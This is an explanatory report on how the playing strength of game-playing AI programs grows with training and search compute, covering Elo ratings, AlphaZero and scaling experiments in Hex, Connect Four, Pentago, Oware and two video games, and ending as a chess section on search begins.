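# How playing strength grows with compute in game-playing AI, and whether the growth levels off

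## Ratings, compute and what a straight line on the chart means

Programs that play chess, Go and similar games choose their moves by computation, and they usually play better with more of it. To measure the improvement, researchers run versions of a program with twice, ten times or a thousand times the computation, have them play one another, and plot the results. In chess, Go, Hex and a number of smaller games, each tenfold increase in the amount of computation, or compute, tends to add a roughly constant number of rating points. Skill plotted against the logarithm of compute therefore falls close to a straight line, at least over some range, but many of these lines flatten somewhere. Reading such a chart requires knowing what the rating points on the vertical axis mean and what the experimenter counted as compute on the horizontal axis.

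### Elo ratings and playing strength

The vertical axis is usually an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master who devised the system for the United States Chess Federation. Every player gets one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the average score between their owners. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The expected score of player 1 against player 2 is

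E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 0.91.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating changes no predictions, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a study of the connection game Hex, Jones (2021) set perfect play at zero, which gives weaker programs negative ratings. Because the zero is arbitrary, a rating of 2,800 in one pool of players need not mean the same skill as 2,800 in another.

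Chess federations update ratings as results come in, moving points from the loser to the winner, with more points moved when the result is surprising. Researchers who compare programs usually collect all the results first and then compute the set of ratings that best fits them.

The Elo formula is a rewriting of an older statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each player a positive number γ for playing strength and sets the expected score at

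E₁ = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

A player of strength 3 scores, on average, three quarters of the points against a player of strength 1. The Elo rating r expresses strength γ on a logarithmic scale: r = 400 · log₁₀ γ.

### From a straight line to a power law

Suppose now that a program's rating rises by s points for each tenfold increase in compute C. This report calls s the slope. Two lines of algebra turn the straight line into a statement about strength:

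r = s · log₁₀ C + b

γ = 10^(r/400) = 10^(b/400) · C^(s/400)

The factor containing b is constant, so γ ∝ C^α, with α = s/400. A straight line in Elo against log compute is therefore equivalent to a power law in playing strength, and the compute exponent α is the line's slope in different units. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, suggest that power laws in games sometimes went unnoticed because people plotted Elo, where a power law looks like a straight line.

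If the slope is 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, α equals 1. Doubling the compute then adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, and a lead of 120 points gives an expected score of 2/3. The Bradley-Terry form gives the same result more directly, because with α = 1 the side with twice the compute has twice the strength, and 2/(2+1) is 2/3. Two players would also split their games two to one if one drew twice as many random numbers as the other and the highest number won.

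| Slope (Elo per tenfold) | Compute exponent α | Elo per doubling | Expected score with 2× compute | Expected score with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 30 | 54% | 64% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 60 | 59% | 76% |
| 400 | 1 | 120 | 67% | 91% |
| 800 | 2 | 241 | 80% | 99% |

When the line is straight, the expected score between two programs depends only on the ratio of their compute. Two weak programs whose compute differs by a factor of two should produce the same average score as two strong programs that differ by the same factor. People can describe this as steady returns, because each multiplication of compute brings the same improvement in the odds, or as steeply diminishing returns, because each equal step up takes ten times as much compute as the step before it. Both descriptions fit the same line, and a lot of the disagreement about these charts arises because writers use different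 ones.

### How the programs choose a move

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes the classic design as two functions. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function gives a position a numeric score. Alan Turing proposed the design in a 1952 paper, and it was still used in Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

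The possible continuations branch out like a tree, hence the name tree search. In the traditional form, minimax, the program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at that depth and works backwards, taking the best score for itself on its own turns and the worst on the opponent's. With thirty legal moves in each position, looking one move further means thirty times as many positions. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips branches that provably cannot change the choice of move, which slows the growth but leaves it exponential. Looking a fixed number of moves further ahead therefore multiplies the compute needed by a fixed factor, which is one reason to plot compute on a logarithmic axis.

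Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples the game tree by following one line of play at a time. It returns more often to moves that have done well, and scores each move by the average result of the lines it has tried from there. Plaat recalls that researchers used to minimax were surprised that a method that deliberately leaves out moves could work. In Go, it worked much better than minimax.

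AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind, combined this kind of search with a neural network, and many of the programs in the following sections descend from it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v, which estimates the final result. On each pass, the search goes down the tree, favoring moves that have a high probability from the network, a good average value so far, and few previous tries. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that estimate in the averages along the path.

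The network begins with random settings and learns by self-play, that is, from games of the program against itself. For every move in these games the search makes 800 passes, and the program picks a move in proportion to how often the search visited it. It stores the position, the visit proportions π and, once the game is over, the result z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

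l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities p that differ from those the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

The training loop makes the network stronger because a network plays better with search than without it. The network is trained to match the search's choices, which are slightly better than its own. As the network improves, so does the search, which then provides better choices to train on. The loop uses no human games.

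### Training compute and search compute

AlphaZero used computation in two stages, first to train its network and then to choose moves during play. Training the chess network took nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and another 64 to adjust the network. The finished program then ran on one machine with four chips and took a minute per move. The computation used in training is called training compute and is needed only once, before the program plays any opponent, while the computation used to choose moves is called search compute and is needed again for every move.

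The term "training compute" can mislead a little, since most of it is spent on search. In Neumann and Gros's Connect Four and Pentago experiments, the network evaluated about 2,000 positions during self-play for each update pass in training, so they left the updates out of the count. They calculated training compute by multiplying the number of training steps by the new positions needed per step, the search passes per move and the compute needed to run the network once. A bigger network takes more compute to train and, under a fixed time limit, completes fewer search passes per move.

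Researchers usually measure training compute in arithmetic operations. They measure search in positions (often called nodes), playouts, visits or seconds, and these units do not convert well between programs. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it defeated. A slope per tenfold increase in nodes therefore compares a program only with itself at different amounts of search.

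Training compute can replace search compute to some extent. Jones found that his Hex programs kept the same strength when he cut the search and lengthened the training, with one replacing the other at a steady rate. He had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation after the fact is that search has to deal only with the position on the board, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up. A curve for training compute with search held fixed still differs from a curve for search compute with training held fixed, so a figure from one should not be applied to the other without saying so.

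### Why a curve bends

Saturation, a fall in the skill gained from each tenfold increase in compute, can come from the game, the program or the way the experimenter measured skill. These causes can look alike on the chart.

Playing strength has a ceiling at perfect play, which never gives away the result a position allows. For small games, researchers can check whether a program has reached this ceiling, because other software can work out the right move by brute force. Neumann and Gros did this for Connect Four and found that where their line went flat, the programs were within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. Chess and Go are far too large for such a check from the opening position, so nobody knows how much today's best programs could still improve.

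Individual programs often stop improving well before reaching perfect play. In the Hex experiments, every training run rose and then levelled off, with larger networks reaching higher ratings. Someone who saw only one run could have concluded that no program could play Hex any better. Jones therefore looked at the compute frontier, the best rating that any of his programs reached at each level of compute, which kept rising until it reached perfect play. Factors other than network size can also limit a program. In Neumann and Gros's experiments with the African game Oware, the largest networks played worse than smaller ones. A larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so neither the game nor the network's capacity explains the drop, and they suspect a fault in training.

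The rating scale can also flatten by itself, most familiarly because of draws. Silver and colleagues remark in a footnote that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess. For example, in 100 games against Stockfish, their program AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%, which the formula converts to a lead of 100 points. Against Elmo, a champion program in shogi (Japanese chess), it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8, a lead of about 400 points. The opponents differ, so comparing the two leads doesn't measure the compression. But a program that never loses and usually draws cannot gain a large rating lead, however much better it understands the game.

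Ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. Large gaps are hard to measure directly because the weaker player so rarely wins. The weakest program in the Connect Four study was rated nearly 1,200 points below the solver, which corresponds to about one win in a thousand games, and several programs never won at all. Experimenters therefore link weak and strong programs through a chain of players in between. Adding up the gaps along the chain assumes that skill is transitive, so that a player who beats the second-best will also beat the third-best. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that when one number per player cannot reproduce all the winning chances, as in a game with cycles, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. In an extreme example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each three times out of four. If the organiser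 schedules only A–B and B–C games, A ends up 382 points above C and is predicted to take 90% of the points against C, even though C beats A most of the time. If the organiser schedules only B–C and C–A games, B ends up 382 points above A.

Real games are less extreme than that, but they don't fit the model exactly either. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of game results and rejected it in all eight. Elo and its close relatives still predicted the next game better than more elaborate systems in six of the eight, including online chess and Go. The paper attributes this to sparse data, because with few games per player a simple model makes fewer serious errors while it is still learning. This is only partly reassuring for compute experiments, which have plenty of data (Jones had each pair of his programs play 1,024 games). With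 many games per player, the more elaborate systems tend to predict better whenever the simple model is wrong.

A better safeguard is to rate the programs again using opponents from outside the group. Neumann and Gros worried that their programs might all share a narrow set of strategies, so they built a range of opponents by adding different amounts of randomness to the Connect Four solver. Ratings from those games alone gave almost the same exponent for network size as the original ratings. Programs rated only against their own earlier versions have not been checked this way, and the bias can make a curve too steep as easily as too flat. Instead of ratings, poker researchers often use exploitability, the amount a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it.

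For each game, we need to know whether the curve bends within the tested range and, if it does, why. A straight line shows that skill kept increasing up to the largest amount of compute tested, with each further gain of the same size taking ten times as much compute. It doesn't show what happens beyond that range. A bend at perfect play reflects the size of the game. A bend in one program's curve may disappear with a larger network or a better training method, and one caused by draws may disappear with a different test. Strong evidence that thinking itself has diminishing returns would be a bend well short of perfect play that appears in many programs, on ratings that hold against outside opponents.

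## Skill in Hex from random play to perfect play

Existing software can show how strong perfect play is on small Hex boards, but not in chess or Go. Jones chose Hex for more practical reasons: the board size is easy to vary, and the rules are simple enough to run huge numbers of games at once on a graphics card.

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides, and the first to join them with an unbroken chain of stones wins. One player always completes a chain, so draws never occur and cannot compress the ratings. The rules are the same on every board size, but the difficulty grows quickly as the board gets larger. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) gives the number of positions on a 7×7 board as roughly 10²².

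MoHex, a program that combines search with knowledge of the game's geometry, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. For example, if two of a player's stones share two empty neighbouring cells, they are effectively connected, because when the opponent fills one cell the player can fill the other. MoHex can therefore determine who wins from many positions without playing them out. Jones's ratings use MoHex's play as their zero point.

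### Two hundred training runs

Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on seven board sizes, from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the compute by changing the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer and the length of training. The smallest network was a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He kept most other settings fixed, including a search of 64 nodes per move in both training and rated games.

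He saved snapshots of each network during training, at exponentially growing intervals, for a total of 2,800. Each snapshot played every other snapshot for the same board 1,024 times, half as each colour, which came to about 700 million games. The best snapshots also played MoHex and won as many games as they lost.

Training took about 500 hours of computation on consumer graphics cards, and the rating games took another 100. On the 9×9 board, the fastest run came within 50 points of perfect play in about three hours on one card.

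### One formula for seven boards

For each board, Jones traced the compute frontier across all the snapshots. These frontiers all had the same shape, with a flat stretch at random play, a straight climb and another flat stretch at perfect play. He fitted them with a single formula, in which n is the length of the board's side and C is the training compute in arithmetic operations:

floor = 570 − 270n

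incline = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430n − 4,400

The predicted rating is the incline, except that it cannot fall below the floor or rise above zero. Putting board sizes into the formula gives these approximate values:

| Board | Rating of random play | Compute at which play starts to improve | Compute for perfect play | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 3 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² | 34 |
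| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 390 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4,400 |

The slope is about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute. Each extra row and column means perfect play takes about seven times as much compute. Jones says that a player with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the games, as in the contest of drawing random numbers, but a slope of 510 points per tenfold gives about 71%. A two-thirds win rate corresponds to a slope of 400. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses that slope as its reference for the gain from independent repeated attempts.

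Two other figures in Jones's text do not fit his own coefficients. He writes that with each step in board size, the compute needed to improve on random play grows fourfold and the distance from random to perfect play grows by 500 points. The coefficients give about twofold and 270 points. The figures in the text are also inconsistent with each other. If the compute needed to improve on random play grew fourfold and the compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold, a slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute would add only about 120 points to the distance. The coefficients seem more reliable, since they match the gap of roughly 2,000 points on the 9×9 board.

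The formula has only one slope for all seven boards, so the fit could not have produced a different slope for each. Later work nonetheless often cites the constant slope as a finding. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), for instance, summarises the experiment as showing a coefficient that stays the same across board sizes. The formula's accurate predictions do support a shared slope. When Jones fitted it to the smaller boards alone, it closely matched the frontiers on the larger boards, and the error shrank exponentially as he added boards to the fit.

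The seven boards also don't provide equally strong evidence for a straight line. On the 3×3 board, going from random to perfect play takes only a threefold increase in compute, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over so short a range. The 9×9 board is a much harder test, because skill rises by nearly 1,900 Elo points over a more than 3,000-fold increase in compute. With a gap that large, a random player would win about one game in 45,000 against a perfect player, so the estimate of the gap depends on games involving many players of intermediate strength.

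### Why the frontier keeps rising when each run levels off

When playing strength is plotted against the logarithm of compute, each training run follows an S-shaped curve, often levelling off well below zero. The frontier, which joins the best stretch of each run, can stay straight because different networks lead at different amounts of compute. A small network needs little compute per game, so it gets through more training games with a given amount of compute and leads early on. It then levels off as it approaches the best play it can represent. A larger network learns more slowly per unit of compute but eventually passes the small one, until it too levels off and a still larger one takes over.

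The gain of 500 points per tenfold is therefore available only to someone who keeps choosing a suitable network as the budget grows.

The frontier also depends on the training method. Jones's line shows what one method can achieve, and a better one could reach the same skill with less compute. Boige and colleagues give a reason to expect this. On the 7×7 board, they compared AlphaZero with a simpler method called approximate value iteration, which trains a network to predict the value of the best position one move ahead and uses no tree search in training. With the same number of training examples, and evaluating at most 49 positions per move, the simpler program won about 69% of its games against an AlphaZero program that made 512 search passes per move. It also took substantially less compute to train.

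The comparison doesn't give a new slope because Boige and colleagues did not measure each method's skill at a range of training budgets. A better method might shift the whole line towards lower compute without changing its slope, or it might make the line steeper, so that each further tenfold increase in compute adds more skill.

### Exchanging training for search

All the ratings so far come from programs that searched 64 nodes per move. Jones also tested snapshots trained on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. More search made them considerably stronger, but each snapshot's strength again followed an S-shaped curve, so extra search, like extra training, improves a given network only up to a point.

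He then asked which combinations of training and search reach the same rating. Over most of the range, ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times as much search. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, programs of equal strength satisfy

1.18 · log₁₀ (training compute) + log₁₀ (search compute) = constant

with a higher constant for a higher rating. Suppose a program needs 64 nodes per move to reach some level. With ten times the training it needs about four nodes. A second tenfold increase would in theory bring it down to a quarter of a node, which is impossible. The exchange stops at one node, where the program plays the network's choice without looking ahead, and this program gets there after about 35 times the original training. Beyond that point more training can still make the program stronger, but there is no search left to save.

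The trade-off between training and search also gives a rough slope for search. If ten times more training adds 510 points and has the same effect as fifteen times more search, then ten times more search should add about 430 points, or 130 per doubling. This estimate holds only on the straight part of the curve and assumes that the slope fitted across all the boards applies to 9×9.

By these figures, a tenfold increase in compute improves play slightly more when it goes to training than when it goes to search. The better choice also depends on how much the program will play, because search uses compute again on every move and training does not. Someone who expects to play millions of games has good reason to train longer and search less. For a single difficult position, it makes more sense to search with an existing network.

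### What breaking even with MoHex proves

In Hex, the first player can always win from an empty board. An extra stone never hurts, so if the second player had a winning method, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that method. People usually correct for this with the pie rule, which lets the second player take over the opening stone, so the first player has a reason to choose a balanced opening. Jones left the rule out and had each pair of programs swap colours instead.

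As a result, a program can break even with MoHex by winning every game in which it moves first. It loses the other games however well it plays. It can use the same opening every time, and it never has to play the closer positions that the pie rule would produce. The top of the curve is perfect play from one starting position, which is a narrower skill than perfect play in Hex.

Boige and colleagues ran a broader test on the 7×7 board, starting games from 128 positions, each two moves into the game, half of them won and half lost according to MoHex. They counted how often a program got a worse result against MoHex than the position allowed. Their AlphaZero programs made such errors at every search budget tried, from 32 to 512 passes. Jones's best programs might not make the same errors, since Boige's programs used different networks and settings and may have been weaker. But a 7×7 program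 would need to be tested this way before anyone could call it perfect in general.

The boards are also small. By the formula, perfect play on a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much compute as on 9×9, or roughly ten months on the same graphics card. Nobody can check this directly, because MoHex plays perfectly only up to 9×9. Without a perfect player to compare against, researchers have to rely on the strongest opponent available.

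*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. In one of its runs on the 13×13 board, a program that combined search with a heuristic played against the same heuristic without search. The program scored 11.5% with 100 search passes per move and 100% with 1,600. Against KataHex, a strong Hex engine, it scored 0% at every budget tested from 100 to 1,600 passes. The program improved greatly against the heuristic alone, but its scores against KataHex did not show this improvement because KataHex was too strong.

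### A similar experiment in two video games

Jones had wondered whether skill would jump at some level of compute, as it might if a program suddenly learned a key idea. Skill grew smoothly instead, but he acknowledged that this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Neumann and Gros later found straight frontiers in Connect Four and Pentago, which are also small two-player board games.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To obtain Elo ratings without an opponent, they ran every trained program on the same levels and compared programs in pairs, counting the higher score on each level as a win. Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations of training compute, the best ratings rose along nearly straight lines, by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in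 Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. These slopes are about half the one in Hex, though scoring higher on a level is not the same as beating an opponent.

Zheng and colleagues tested their lines well beyond the data used to fit them, which most such studies don't do. At 10¹⁸ operations the predictions were off by about 40 points, too high for Starpilot and too low for Craftax. At 10¹⁹ both were about 80 points too high. The last tenfold increase in compute added only about 100 points in Craftax instead of the predicted 224, and the program's score of 54% on the benchmark left plenty of room for improvement. Growth could therefore be slowing well short of the game's ceiling. But the choice of network may explain part of the shortfall. At 10¹⁹ they trained only the network size that their formula recommended, while at 10¹⁸ they had tried several and kept the best. In Craftax at 10¹⁸, the recommended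 size scored 25 points lower than the best one.

The best network size also changed less regularly with compute in Craftax than in Hex. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, fell behind at three times that budget, and led again by 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues trace this to a change in what the programs were learning. At first they scored by fighting enemies, but then they discovered how to reach a dungeon, which scored higher, and largely stopped fighting. Because one skill replaced the other, the programs had little use for a larger network during the change, and the smaller one could train on more of the game for the same compute.

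## Power laws in Connect Four and Pentago, and their failure in Oware and Checkers

In Craftax, a larger network fell behind a smaller one for a while and then recovered. Neumann and Gros found that in some board games, increasing the network's size kept improving play until it was nearly perfect, but in others, networks beyond a certain size played worse.

Playing strength scaled well with compute in Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into the seven columns of an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place a marble on a 6×6 board, then turn one quarter of the board by 90 degrees, and try to line up five. A search has at most seven moves to consider each turn in Connect Four but up to 288 in Pentago.

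### Three exponents

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs with networks from 4 to 256 neurons wide, six times per width from different random settings. Every program made 300 search passes per move, in training and in rated games. The rating pools included versions saved during training and held 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs.

Among programs trained until they stopped improving, playing strength grew as a power of N, the number of adjustable parameters in the network. Along the compute frontier, strength grew as a power of the training compute C. The researchers also asked which network size was best at each level of compute. The table includes Oware, a game covered later in this section, where the fit was less reliable.

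| Game | Exponent for network size | Exponent for compute | Elo per tenfold compute | Exponent for best size against compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 220 | 0.62 |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 220 | 0.63 |
| Oware | 0.75 | 0.37 | 148 | 0.49 |

The last exponent follows from the other two. Write α_N for the size exponent and α_C for the compute exponent:

γ ∝ N^α_N for fully trained networks

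γ ∝ C^α_C for networks of the best size

Setting the two equal gives N_best^α_N ∝ C^α_C, and therefore

N_best ∝ C^(α_C/α_N)

For Connect Four, dividing the compute exponent (0.55) by the network-size exponent (0.88) gives about 0.62, the exponent for how the best network size grows with compute. This calculation assumes that the best network at each budget reaches the same fraction of the strength it would have after unlimited training. Neumann and Gros checked the result by drawing a line with this exponent through the best sizes they had observed, adjusting only its height. The line fitted well for both Connect Four and Pentago.

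With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 times as large and trains on about 2.4 times as many positions. Its training ends long before it stops improving, because the remaining compute would be better used on a larger network.

### Why the slope differs from Hex

In Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength rises by 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. This is less than half the rate Jones found in Hex, where the compute exponent was about 1.3. A program with twice its opponent's compute scores about 59% in Connect Four or Pentago, compared with 71% in Hex.

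Neumann and Gros consider the existence of power laws more important than their exponents, which they expect to change with the training settings. They point in particular to the number of positions searched per move, the frequency of training updates, and how often the updated network takes over self-play. Jones searched 64 nodes per move, while Neumann and Gros searched 300. He also varied the number of layers as well as their width, which gave him more networks to choose from at each compute budget. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences from the effect of the game itself.

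The size exponent also depends heavily on the length of training. In shorter runs that Neumann and Gros reported in *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the exponent for Connect Four was 0.35 with two hidden layers and 0.43 with three, and the exponent for Pentago was 0.65. Those runs lasted 2,000 to 4,000 training steps, which they thought was enough for even the largest networks to finish improving. With 10,000 steps, the exponents for both games were about 0.88. Because two such different games shared an exponent, Neumann and Gros suggested that games might fall into classes with common exponents. But two games are weak evidence for such a class, especially since the exponents matched only in the longer runs and Oware did not share them.

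The shorter study also tested whether the straight lines depended on the Elo formula. It recalculated the ratings with PolyRank, which estimates from the games themselves how ratings relate to results. The lines stayed roughly straight but flattened slightly for larger networks, most noticeably in Connect Four.

### The end of the Connect Four line

In the longer Connect Four runs, playing strength levelled off among the largest networks. These programs were all within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver and would score about 48.6% against it, so they had almost no room to improve.

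To rate the programs against outside opponents, Neumann and Gros weakened this solver by making its moves partly random. The solver gives each legal move a score q, which is 42 (the number of cells on the board) minus the number of turns until one side can force a win, with a minus sign if the player to move is losing. The weakened solver picks each move with a probability proportional to

e^(q/T)

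where T is a setting called temperature. At zero temperature, the solver always takes the fastest win, or a draw if it cannot win, or the slowest loss if it cannot draw. At very high temperatures it moves at random. The temperatures in between gave opponents across the whole range of skill.

The researchers then rated the AlphaZero programs using only games that involved a solver, and the exponent for network size was almost identical. Ratings taken from games among related programs can exaggerate progress, but this check makes that an unlikely explanation for the Connect Four result. The check isn't quite an independent measurement of skill because all the solvers share one strategy, which may be why the ratings of the smaller networks were more scattered. It also covered only network size, so the compute exponent still depends on the original ratings.

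### Were AlphaZero's networks too small?

If the best network size grows with compute as it did in Connect Four and Pentago, DeepMind may have trained networks that were too small. Neumann and Gros extended their trend line for the best size to the compute that DeepMind spent on AlphaZero and on AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor in Go. Both networks were far smaller than the best size on that line. By this estimate, DeepMind could have reached higher ratings in the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger.

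If so, the long, nearly flat stretches at the end of both programs' training curves would instead indicate that each network was too small for its compute budget, and that dividing the same compute better between network size and training length would have produced further gains.

The estimate extrapolates a long way, though, from networks at most 256 neurons wide on small boards. Neumann and Gros point out that Go, chess and shogi have larger boards, more legal moves and different ways to win, and that DeepMind used a different kind of network. The estimate also depends heavily on the exponent. With the Oware value of 0.49, the DeepMind networks would still be too small, but by much less. Over a millionfold increase in compute, using 0.49 instead of 0.62 changes the recommended size by a factor of six.

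Zheng and colleagues later found even lower exponents in other games, 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, measuring network size as the compute used per frame. They also found that moderate errors in network size reduce playing strength only slightly. At 10¹⁸ operations, their formula gave a network 31% too large for Starpilot, which lowered its rating by only 8 Elo points. A hundredfold error could lower it much more.

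*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a small, inconclusive test of whether a larger network plays better chess. An AlphaZero-style program with a 6.3-million-parameter network was trained for two and a half days on eight graphics cards. A larger network built from it regained the original's strength but did not surpass it in the training time available. Larger networks often need longer to show an advantage, so the test doesn't rule one out.

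Smaller networks also run faster during play, which gave DeepMind a practical reason to prefer them. Neumann and Gros tested the effect of this in Connect Four by giving fully trained networks equal compute per move, so the smallest could run up to a hundred times as many search passes as the largest. Larger networks were stronger up to a certain size, beyond which the reduction in search outweighed the benefit of a better network. That size was larger when the program had more compute per move. The best network for a given training budget may therefore be too slow for timed games.

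### Common positions and Zipf's law

The experiments so far show that strength follows a power law without explaining why. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, Neumann and Gros looked for a reason in how often each position comes up. Zipf's law, best known from word counts, is the observation that the frequency of an item is roughly proportional to

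1/n^a

where n is the item's rank from most to least common. In English text the exponent a is close to 1, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Positions in the Connect Four and Pentago training games followed the same pattern, with exponents between about 0.8 and 1.

Most of this pattern comes from the branching of the game. Suppose each player picks at random from seven moves and different sequences of moves never lead to the same position. After one move there are seven positions, each occurring in a seventh of the games. After two moves there are 49, each occurring in one game out of 49. Each further move brings seven times as many positions, each a seventh as common, so the frequency of the nth most common position is roughly proportional to 1/n. In real games, the rules and the programs' preferences smooth out the drops in frequency from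 one move to the next.

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models improve as a power law because they learn separate skills one at a time, from most to least frequent. Each skill takes up some of the network, so a larger network also learns rarer skills. The AlphaZero programs partly fit this description. They predicted the winner most accurately in the most common positions and less accurately in rarer ones, and larger networks were more accurate overall. The common positions are mostly openings, with the whole game still to come, and a conventional solver takes far longer on them than on rare ones, so the programs' higher accuracy there isn't because the positions are easy.

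But accuracy declined gradually with rank, whereas the theory predicts a sharp drop at the rank where the network reaches its capacity. The theory's formula doesn't transfer directly either. It has error falling with network size according to the exponent a − 1, so larger networks should bring no improvement when a is at or below 1, as it is in these games. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that they have no complete model for deriving Elo ratings from the frequency of positions.

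Their most direct test varied the temperature again, this time for the AlphaZero programs. At low temperatures, a program nearly always plays its preferred move, so the same few games recur. Lowering the temperature changed the Zipf exponent and the size exponent together, over a range in which the programs' chance of choosing a correct move stayed the same. Neumann and Gros conclude that the mix of positions affects the scaling law. But they changed the mix only in the rated games, after training had ended. The test therefore shows that the measured exponent depends on which positions occur in those games, but not that position frequencies in training produce the power law. At the lowest temperatures, the few repeated games also made up 75% to 90% of all positions visited, which makes the exponent for the rest hard to interpret.

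### When larger networks play worse

In Oware, players pick up seeds from one of twelve pits, sow them around the board and capture some of their opponent's. In both Oware and Checkers, the ratings rose with network size along a straight line and then fell, a decline researchers call inverse scaling. At least in Oware, the programs still had room to improve, since another set trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

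Oware's compute frontier stays straight over several orders of magnitude. It doesn't show the decline because the weak large networks are never the best at any compute budget. The frontier would presumably flatten at higher budgets unless someone fixed the training, since no larger network would play better than the best smaller ones.

Neumann and Gros at first suspected that the failure came from how the board is represented in the network's input. Their Oware networks receive the number of seeds in each pit, while the Connect Four and Pentago networks receive yes-or-no values for each cell. Large networks had also failed on a simple test problem with numerical inputs. They trained properly once Neumann and Gros added a rule from AlphaGo Zero, under which a new network takes over self-play only after beating the current one.

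*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* offers a different explanation, based on how the games end. Connect Four and Pentago fill up an empty board, so the number of possible positions is still large at the end. Oware and Checkers remove pieces until few are left, and many games pass through the same endings. For example, two kings can stand on a checkers board in only 992 ways. Some endings are therefore as common as openings. In Oware, the hundred or so most common positions are all openings, but further down the list more than 80% are endings.

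Small networks predicted openings well but endings badly, while large networks were better on endings and worse on openings. The worse opening predictions matter more, because search depends on the network early in the game but can find the right move near the end with little help from it.

Neumann and Gros also followed the largest Oware network through training. Its predictions for endings improved throughout, but those for openings improved at first and then got worse. The researchers suggest this happens because the correct answers for openings change during training. The likely result from an opening position depends heavily on how well both sides play, whereas a position just before the end usually has the same result whoever is playing. As the programs improve, a network has to revise its opening predictions, and earlier research found that such revisions can leave some neurons permanently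 inactive. A small network has learned little except openings, so its errors are large and training corrects them, but a large network already predicts the many endings well. Its average error therefore stays low, and training may settle at that level without correcting the opening predictions.

The measurements clearly show that accuracy in Oware improves on endings at the expense of openings, but the cause is less certain. If late positions alone were responsible, removing them from the training data should have been enough to fix the problem, but it wasn't. Neumann and Gros reply that positions may be a poor stand-in for the skills the network learns. In Checkers, the change from openings to endings is more gradual, and showing its effect would take far more games. Their analysis also leaves out positions that occurred only once, which make up most of the positions in training.

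Large networks can also fail for reasons unrelated to endings. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that enlarging a network often makes a program worse at games it plays from screen images. It attributes most of the damage to the connection between the image-processing layers and the rest of the network. Performance rose sharply when the later layers received better-organised information. A similar fault could contribute to the failure in Oware, but it would not explain why networks trained by the same method kept improving with size in Connect Four and Pentago.

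If endings are the cause, chess and Go should be less vulnerable. A game of Go usually finishes with many stones on the board, and checkmate can come while most of the pieces are still in play.

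## What each doubling of search is worth in chess

The exponents for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago describe training. For the effect of search, chess has the longest record, going back to the 1970s, because the experiment needs only a finished program. The experimenter gives one copy of the program twice as much time, or twice as many positions to examine, plays it against an ordinary copy, and converts the score into Elo points. When this is repeated with more and more compute, the gain from each doubling usually shrinks in chess.

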